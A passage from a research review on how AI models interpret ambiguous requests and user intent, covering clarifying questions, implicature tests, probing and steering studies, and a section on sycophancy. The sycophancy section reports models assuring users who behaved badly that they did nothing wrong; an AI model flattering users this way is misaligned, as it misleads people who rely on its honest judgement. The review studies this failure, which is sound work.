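The last row suggests that training with rewards taught the model something general about ambiguity, while training on example answers mostly taught it the features of one dataset. Annotators also judged that about nine in ten of the model's readings matched the answers it had paired with them.

The main drawback was unnecessary answers to clear questions. In the conversational dataset, only 40.7% of the trained model's answers to clear questions were correct, which works out to an average of more than two answers per question when only one was needed. Prompting alone gave almost the same figure, so training neither caused nor fixed the problem. The training data had three ambiguous questions for every clear one, and the reward didn't penalize extra readings of the ambiguous ones. Saparina and Lapata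 argue that when safety is at stake, a few extra readings are better than silently choosing the wrong one. For everyday requests, users might find them tiresome, and the reward didn't account for the time people spend reading.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with an earlier one trained to ask clarifying questions. Theirs scored 83.0 on similarity to the correct answers, and the earlier one scored 75.1. The two started from different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing readings instead of asking.

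Listing readings works best when there are only a few. Saparina and Lapata suggest that asking may be better when there are more than five. Listing also suits ambiguous requests better than underspecified ones. A model can list both readings of "Delete the old comments and footnotes", but it can't list every way to improve a letter.

### Choosing the most informative question

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method for choosing which questions to ask a user with no history. In the paper's example, a physical therapist asking about treating lower back pain might want a precise clinical answer, while a patient might want a simple one. CAPE first learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. For a new user, it asks about one preference at a time, updates its estimate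 of the user by Bayes' rule, as in the flight experiments, and then predicts all the user's preferences, including ones it never asked about. A separate language model then writes the reply.

One version of CAPE picks the question with the highest information gain, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user:

gain = H(z) − Σ p(v) H(z | v).

Here z is a hidden summary of the user, such as a type, and v is a possible answer. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

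In an invented example, a user is equally likely to be formal or casual, so H(z) is 1 bit. The assistant could ask whether she wants a conversational tone, and 90% of casual users and 10% of formal users would say yes. Either answer would make the assistant 90% sure of her type, reducing the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. The assistant could instead ask whether she wants worked examples, and 60% of casual users and 50% of formal users would say yes. A yes would raise the probability that she is casual only to 55%, and a no would lower it to 44%, so the gain is about 0.007 bits.

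Of these two questions, the one about tone has the higher information gain because its answer also helps predict other preferences. A simpler rule, asking whichever question has the least predictable answer, would barely distinguish between them, since their answers are almost equally unpredictable, at 1.00 and 0.99 bits.

But information gain measures what the assistant learns about the user, whether or not that would change the reply, so it differs from the value of asking. If formal and casual users want the same treatment for back pain, explained the same way, finding out which type a user is has no value, however many bits it provides.

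Bose and colleagues tested CAPE with simulated users who cared about two to four things each, out of up to 15 that CAPE could ask about. In the table, a reply written with no information about the user's preferences scores 0, and a reply written with the user's full profile scores 100. The three methods that asked questions could each ask five.

| Topic | Prompted language model | Model trained by reinforcement learning | Average preferences, no questions | CAPE |
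|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22.3 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 29.1 | 76.2 | 74.3 | 80.1 |
| Social situations | 31.4 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 18.2 | 55.2 | 72.4 | 78.2 |

CAPE did best on every topic, but most of its score came from knowing what people generally want. Its five questions added only 4 to 6 points to what the population prior scored without any questions, or about one point per question. If answering a question is more trouble to the user than a one-point gain is worth, using the population prior alone would be better. Choosing questions carefully made a modest difference: CAPE's questions closed 24% of the remaining gap, compared with 21% for random questions, which amounts to asking each user about one fewer question.

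The prompted language model asked five questions and still did far worse than the average, although it had no data about other users. The model trained by reinforcement learning had such data but often ignored the user's answers. On mathematics, it asked everyone the same questions in the same order. CAPE's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time when two users gave it different answers.

CAPE needs a list of possible preferences for each kind of task and complete profiles from many other people.

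### Learning to ask from hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to write its own questions instead of choosing them from a list. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, questioned a simulated user who had the full description but answered only what the model asked. It then wrote a new description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in this new description.

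For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts, and training favoured those that did better than the group average. If a detail is so easy to guess that nearly every attempt recovers it, recovering it gives an attempt almost no advantage. The assistant gains more by asking about details it couldn't have guessed.

Some simulated users answered every question, while others lost patience. If the assistant could ask up to B questions, the probability that an impatient user answered no more than b of them was

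(b / B)^1.5.

With ten possible questions, for example, there was a 35% chance that the user would answer five or fewer. When users stopped answering, the assistant wrote its description with the information it had. This is similar to the row in the first table where users who won't answer still get both edits. It makes asking less risky than it would be if users left.

With patient users and one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained one 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so the training had made the model better at asking questions but not at guessing. Surprisingly, with impatient users, the model trained on patient users recovered more of the details (69.1%) than the one trained on impatient users (65.9%).

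The trained models were worse at choosing when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask, up to two per hidden detail, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask exactly one per detail. In most conditions, they also asked significantly fewer questions when they could choose.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem in a wider range of models, including GPT-5. When a logic problem was missing two facts, models underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

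Most models recovered from a poor first question. If their second question asked for a needed fact, they ended up with enough information nearly as often as if their first had. Order mattered more in a set of medical problems, where one finding determines which test makes sense next. There, models that asked for everything they needed but in the wrong order were less accurate. The models were missing facts about a problem, so these results may not apply to questions about what a user wants.

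Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on 76 people, who each completed six rounds, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
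| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model produced better images with fewer questions, although the gains were small on a scale where 1 means identical. Its questions were about 21 words longer. People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more, so counting questions understates the effort. The improvement was clearest when people answered three to five questions, and the team found no significant difference when they answered one or none.

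Real users' patience also differed from the simulation. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have explained enough, and keep going if something important is missing. If so, the chance that a user gives up depends on whether the questions seem useful, rather than being fixed at 20% as in the invented example.

These people knew what they wanted much more precisely than a typical user does, because the photograph stayed in front of them. Their first prompts were also long, with a median of 74 words. Detailed questions may be harder to answer for users who haven't yet decided what they want.

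### When asking makes things worse

Getting an answer from the user can leave an actual model worse off, whereas an ideal assistant would ignore an answer that didn't help. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) demonstrated this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* with planning puzzles in which the user had told a robot only some of their goals. They compare the situation to asking a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from a current account and triggers overdraft fees.

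In one type of puzzle, a user might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and the robot holding block 2, but mention only the first goal. The models had to name every goal. To help, Sikes and Sreedharan gave them the user's plan, which relied on mistaken beliefs about where things were at the start. The plan contained strong clues about the hidden goals, so the models had far more context than a short prompt provides.

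No model asked a question unless told to, which isn't very surprising because they were prompted directly for the goals. In a second experiment, the team told the models to ask questions first, and a DeepSeek model with access to the goals answered their questions. The table shows how often each model named every goal and added no wrong ones, with the same wording before and after. It includes only the puzzles the models finished.

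| Type of puzzle | Qwen3.5-27B, without asking | Qwen3.5-27B, after asking | Gemma-4-26B, without asking | Gemma-4-26B, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 19% | 27% | 13% | 42% |
| Serving snacks | 24% | 13% | 20% | 18% |
| Driving deliveries | 39% | 31% | 31% | 32% |
| Planetary rovers | 52% | 37% | 22% | 21% |
| Satellites | 12% | 11% | 4% | 8% |

Asking questions helped Gemma greatly on the block puzzles but made Qwen worse on four of the five types of puzzle. After asking, the models more often added goals the user didn't have. On the rover puzzles, the share of Qwen's answers with added goals rose from 5% to 34%. This was partly because the simulated user sometimes gave false information, such as claiming that an incomplete list of goals was complete. Real users also give unclear or mistaken answers, so an assistant has to judge how far to rely on those answers.

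At other times, the simulated user simply listed the goals. Even so, after asking, each model named all the goals correctly in fewer than half the puzzles of every type.

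## Inferring an intent without acting on it, 2023 to 2026

An assistant can work out what a user wants and still reply as if it hadn't. Suppose a user writes that she is proud of a birdhouse she just finished, and the assistant offers tips for improving it. The assistant may have missed that she wanted a kind word, or it may have recognized this and offered the tips anyway. The reply is the same in both cases, so they can't be told apart from replies alone.

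### Tests of implied meaning

Grice's account suggests testing whether a model can tell what a remark implies. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the reply implied yes or no. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he replies that he has to work. Each exchange was completed with either "which means yes" or "which means no", and a model was correct if it gave the right version the higher probability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities, so they had to answer yes or no.

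People were right 86.2% of the time on average. Without examples in the prompt, base models scored 51% to 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Three OpenAI models fine-tuned on varied instructions scored 71% to 72%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the prompt included five examples with the reasoning written out. In one exchange where this helped, someone asks if there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 usually recognised the implication that there is a bus only when it reasoned first.

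The base models may have scored low because the test's format was unfamiliar, rather than because predicting text had failed to teach them what people mean. One Cohere model improved from 60.2% to 72.8% after a single example. Examples with random answers worked as well as those with correct answers, so Ruis and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

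Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, used messages closer to what people send to assistants. They wrote 30 messages and had 51 people sort them by whether the sender mainly wanted information, guidance, or a response to a feeling. By their definitions, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is a request for guidance. For a typical message, 72% of people chose the most common label, but for the most divisive one only 43% did. GPT-4o chose people's most common label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, and GPT-3.5 for 10, which is no better than guessing.

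Hota and Jokinen then tested whether a model replied better if the prompt described the type of message it had received. Another 84 people rated the replies on a five-point scale, and the description raised the ratings by up to 0.4 points, depending on the type of message. In a follow-up, people compared ten pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the description 67.6% of the time. Hota and Jokinen had chosen these pairs from cases where the ratings differed by more than two points, so the figure doesn't apply to replies in general.

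The benefit of the description didn't differ significantly between models, even though GPT-4o could already identify the type of most messages and should have learned little from it. Perhaps GPT-4o can identify an intent but doesn't fully use it unless the prompt draws attention to it. The description may also have helped by suggesting what a good reply should do. Mistral 7B, by contrast, agreed with people on only 16 of the 30 messages, but its replies were among the highest rated.

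In *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), a model has to act on what it infers. It helps a simulated partner reach a gem on a grid with locked doors. In one scenario, the partner walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. A yellow door behind it also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful model brings both keys. Of the 20 scenarios, 12 had incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The team scored separately whether the model identified the partner's intent and whether it planned and acted well.

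GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as 52 people who played the same role, but the models needed seven worked examples, while the people had only two walkthroughs. Saad and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which inferring a partner's state of mind improved understanding but not the team's performance.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested models that process both images and text in a game about which of two boxes held a treasure. In some rounds, a model's movement didn't match the belief it had stated, because it failed to turn a direction described in words into a movement. Such difficulty carrying out an action can't explain the tips about the birdhouse, since any assistant can write congratulations.

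Even when a model correctly fills in what most speakers leave out, it may not have understood the particular speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave models building instructions with details missing. With a speaker who expected listeners to fill the gaps from context, the models did so 89% to 98% of the time. With a more literal speaker, they still leaned towards the reading that context suggested, but some of their choices looked like guesses. People did much the same.

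### The birdhouse experiment

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) looked for the sender's intent inside the model. In each of 120 messages, the sender shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either recognition or criticism. The two messages about each object ended the same way, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differed only in the sentence before that ending, which either expressed pride in the object or asked the reader to be blunt about its flaws.

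Kwon wrote eight versions of each opening, trained a linear probe to distinguish the two intents using seven pairs of openings, then tested it on messages that used the eighth. The probe used the model's activations just before the reply, after the shared ending, so any difference had to come from the opening. On Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe was right 74% of the time at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that used only word counts scored 48%, because the words that indicated the intent in the seven training pairs didn't appear in the eighth.

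The probe reached 100% on all six models in the main experiment, which came from four families and had up to 14 billion parameters, and 99% on the base versions of two of them. This supports the claim that models learn such representations by predicting text, before any assistant training. It also suggests that a base model could score poorly on a test like the one by Ruis and colleagues and still have the relevant information, although the two tasks are different.

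Word counts are a weak baseline because they treat "flaws" and "weak points" as unrelated. A classifier that recognised synonyms might also have done well. The intent in these messages was close to explicit, so a model that could recognise paraphrases might not have had to infer anything further.

Kwon ran several checks on what the probe was detecting:

- *Requests.* The messages seeking criticism contained a request, and the others didn't, so the probe might have detected only that. When Kwon made both kinds of sender ask for something, for example by having one say "please just celebrate this with me", the probe was still right 89% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and layer. Word counts scored 69%.
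- *Implied intent.* Kwon replaced the openings with facts that only hinted at what the sender wanted. The birdhouse was a birthday present for the sender's mother, or it was going in a portfolio. The probe scored 87% to 95% across the six models, and word counts scored 65%.
- *Warmth.* Birthdays are a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe might have picked up tone. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each intent, trained the probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 83% on Qwen-3B but only 63% on Llama-8B, where guessing would score 50%.

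The last result leaves some doubt about how well the probe separates intent from tone in Llama. The experiment also has no ground truth for implied intent. Kwon assigned the intents, so the probe recovers what most people would presumably take the sender to want. Someone who has made a birthday present may want to hear about its flaws while there is time to fix them.

### Does the model use the intent?

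Kwon then used a list of phrases typical of feedback to score the replies, counting a reply as honouring the wish for recognition if it didn't offer feedback. Qwen-3B honoured the wish 65% of the time, although the probe could identify the intent every time. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and their majority judgements mostly agreed with the list-based scores.

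Kwon steered the model using a probe's weights as the direction. Steering worked at layer 30 but not at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, though the two attempts also found the direction by different methods. The table shows how often each model honoured the wish for recognition in 60 messages.

| Model | Default | Steered towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
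| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Three of the six models had a clear gap between what the probe could detect and what they did. The other three already honoured most of the wishes. Qwen2.5-32B honoured about 78% without steering, so the gap doesn't simply shrink as models get larger. For Qwen-3B and Llama-8B, Kwon also chose the steering layer and strength using half the objects and tested them on the other half, where the improvement held.

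Kwon concludes that these models represent the intent but don't reliably act on it. Their replies still depend on the intent to some extent. By default, the three models with a gap offered feedback on 35% to 43% of the messages seeking recognition and 68% to 80% of those seeking criticism. If the two intents are equally common, knowing the sender's intent provides 1 bit of information. Qwen-3B's rates imply that whether it offers feedback provides about 0.15 bits about that intent. The rest of the reply may provide more, but this is a rough measure of how much of the available information the model uses.

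Some of the failures may also be reasonable replies. One that counted against Qwen began "That sounds exciting!" and offered feedback. The sender had said she was proud of her work, but she hadn't said she didn't want advice. Congratulating her and offering feedback suits her whether or not she wants advice, with little inconvenience to her.

Steering doesn't show that the model has started using what it inferred, because Kwon added the same vector whatever the sender wanted. When Kwon applied it to messages that asked for blunt criticism, the share of replies offering feedback fell from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12% on the two smaller Qwen models, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. Pushing a model to congratulate everyone would satisfy more of the senders who wanted recognition even if the model had inferred nothing about what they wanted. To show that a model was using its own inference, an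 intervention would have to reduce feedback for senders who wanted recognition and increase it for those who wanted criticism.

Kwon argues that the direction does more than turn feedback on or off. A direction fitted to whether replies contained feedback was nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13. On 24 messages, steering Qwen-3B towards criticism produced 14 more replies with feedback than steering it towards recognition. Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same strength, and the largest difference any of them produced was 13.

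The 98% also applies only to the start of a reply, because Kwon cut replies off after 40 tokens. In a separate test on 24 messages, three of Qwen-3B's steered replies contained feedback when they were limited to 45 tokens, and 17 did when the limit was 100. The small model congratulated the sender and then went back to giving advice.

Telling Qwen-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share of wishes it honoured from 65% to 93%. But a vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the share to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model interpreted this instruction as permission to help. If so, asking an assistant to think about the user's intent can strengthen its assumption that users want advice.

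Kwon also compared where in the network the probe and steering worked. On Qwen-3B, the probe was perfectly accurate at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. At layer 28, steering made the model honour every wish. The intent may therefore be available several layers before the model uses it. Kwon notes that the same delay might appear for information that a model does use, which the experiment did not test.

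Results were weaker for other intents. Kwon tested senders who wanted either to vent or to solve a problem, and the same gap appeared in Qwen-3B but barely in Llama-8B. These intents were also easier to detect from the wording, with word counts scoring 79%. For senders who implied that they wanted either support or help, the probe scored 71% to 86%, compared with 57% for word counts, but random directions steered the replies about as well as the probe's direction.

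The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its strongest results come from a single contrast in messages built from templates. It covers open models of up to 32 billion parameters, since outsiders can't examine the activations of the leading commercial ones. Kwon also wrote 23 test messages without a template. The probe classified all of them correctly, and the gap appeared again, but none of the messages came from a real user.

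### Sycophancy as a misread intent

The opposite failure is too much reassurance. A sycophantic assistant tells users what they want to hear, for example by assuring someone who has behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose that models do this because they wrongly assume that the user wants reassurance.

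They ask the model, before it replies, to list the three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. When one user asked if it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by the signs, 0.3 that they wanted to feel justified, and 0.2 that they were rebelling against social rules. In a second version, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as how much the user is seeking validation, objectivity or information.

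The team collected open-ended descriptions for 500 messages from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets contained personal dilemmas on which models tend to be sycophantic. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions for these dilemmas, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses on average. On posts from a forum where people ask if they have behaved badly, the phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini's. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the descriptions for the personal dilemmas but only 2% for ordinary chatbot conversations, so the models were responding to the kind of message rather than assuming that everyone wants validation.

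To check these guesses, people saw a model's first, fifth and tenth most likely descriptions for each of 90 messages, picked the best and rated its accuracy out of 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.3, and Gemini and Llama-70B averaged 3.7. These averages overstate how accurate the descriptions were overall, because people rated only the best of the three. They picked the model's top description more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini.

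On the nine fixed questions, the largest models reached an average AUC of about 0.72. This means that when people thought one user was seeking something and another wasn't, the model gave the first user the higher score about 72% of the time. Like OpenAI's labellers, these people hadn't sent the messages themselves, so their agreement doesn't show what the senders wanted.

Cheng and colleagues then trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict the scores, and steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support" made replies more validating, while steering towards "the user is seeking information" made them less validating and made the models slightly less willing to accept a flawed premise. The effect on factual errors was weak, perhaps because a model can't correct a mistake about cancer treatment if it doesn't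 know the right answer.

Steering the model towards the assumption "the user is seeking objectivity" unexpectedly made its replies more evasive, possibly because it became less likely to give an opinion. A correct assumption about the user can therefore make a reply less useful.

Steering the assumptions lowered a separate model's score for reply quality by at most about 10%, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50%. The team takes this as evidence that assumptions about users underlie sycophantic behaviour. But as with the demographic probes, the steering may have worked through something other than the named assumption, such as emotional language in the message.

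### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues suggest that models overestimate how often people want reassurance because they learned from conversations between people, and people want different things from an AI. They showed one group of participants a set of questions and asked what kind of support the questioner was seeking. Another group imagined asking an AI the same questions and said what kind of support they would expect.

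| Questions | Reassurance or comfort, from a person | Reassurance or comfort, from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 48 written to seek validation indirectly | 94% | 58% |
| 50 from the forum about bad behaviour | 68% | 54% |

The rest expected objective information or advice. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since what someone is seeking isn't the same as what they expect to get. In another test, participants read a text described either as a message or as a message to an AI, and judged what its writer wanted. They again thought people wanted more information and practical help from an AI.

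Even with an AI, 54% of the answers were reassurance or comfort, so a model that had to choose one reading of these questions would be right more often than not if it chose reassurance. Its mistake would be to treat that reading as nearly certain, when a reply could acknowledge the person's feelings and also give an honest judgement. The suggestion that training on human conversation causes this mistake is plausible, but the team didn't test it by training models on different data.

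The models were also slow to change their assumptions. In simulated conversations, a user sought validation for the first half and then said outright that they wanted objectivity. At the end, the models still scored this user 0.39 higher on seeking validation, on a scale from 0 to 1, than users who had wanted objectivity all along. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns more generally that an agent may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without revising it properly when new evidence arrives.

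Asking a model for its assumptions can also make its replies worse. When Cheng and colleagues had models fill in the nine scores before replying, the replies were sometimes more sycophantic than usual. Kwon's vague instruction to consider what the sender was looking for had a similar effect.

### Telling the two failures apart

According to Kwon, the model infers the right intent but doesn't use it, whereas Cheng and colleagues think it assumes the wrong intent and acts on it. A model that assumes the wrong intent needs better evidence or a better prior. More evidence won't help a model that has already inferred the right one, so training has to change how its inferences affect its replies.

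Both diagnoses could be true of the same reply. Kwon's probe was trained on the intents assigned to the senders, so it doesn't show what the model assumed. A model's activations could distinguish the proud sender from the one asking for criticism while the model still assumed that both would like advice.

As a first step, researchers could combine the two methods by asking Qwen-7B what each of Kwon's senders wants, in a separate run so that the question doesn't affect the reply. If the model answers "recognition" for the proud sender but its reply offers her tips, it has failed to use its inference. If it answers "feedback", its inference is wrong. However, the model's stated assumption may differ from the one that shapes its reply, so researchers would also need to check the answer against the activations.

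A stronger experiment would use real people who write down privately what they want before they see any reply. It would then have three steps:

1. Train a probe on other messages where the user states the intent outright and the model complies. This gives a reading of the intent the model is acting on, which may differ from the intent the user has.
2. Apply the probe to the replies that failed, and compare its readings with what those users wrote down.
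3. Change only the part of the activations that the probe reads, setting it to the level typical of messages that state the right intent. Then generate the reply again.

The level of steering matters in the last step because strong steering can make a model congratulate anyone, whichever diagnosis is correct. Setting the reading to its ordinary level should change the reply only if the reading was wrong before.

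| What went wrong | Probe's reading in failed cases | Effect of setting the right reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the intent | Wrong | The reply improves |
| The model didn't use the intent | Right | Little change |
| The message held no evidence of the intent | The same for users who want different things | The reply improves, but only because the researchers supplied the answer |

Some sycophantic replies would fit none of these rows. A man who has treated a friend badly may want to hear that he was right, and an assistant that correctly infers this and tells him so has acted on his intent. Whether it should do so depends on what assistants owe their users. Kwon makes a similar point about the birdhouse, where a warm reader might still mention a loose nail.
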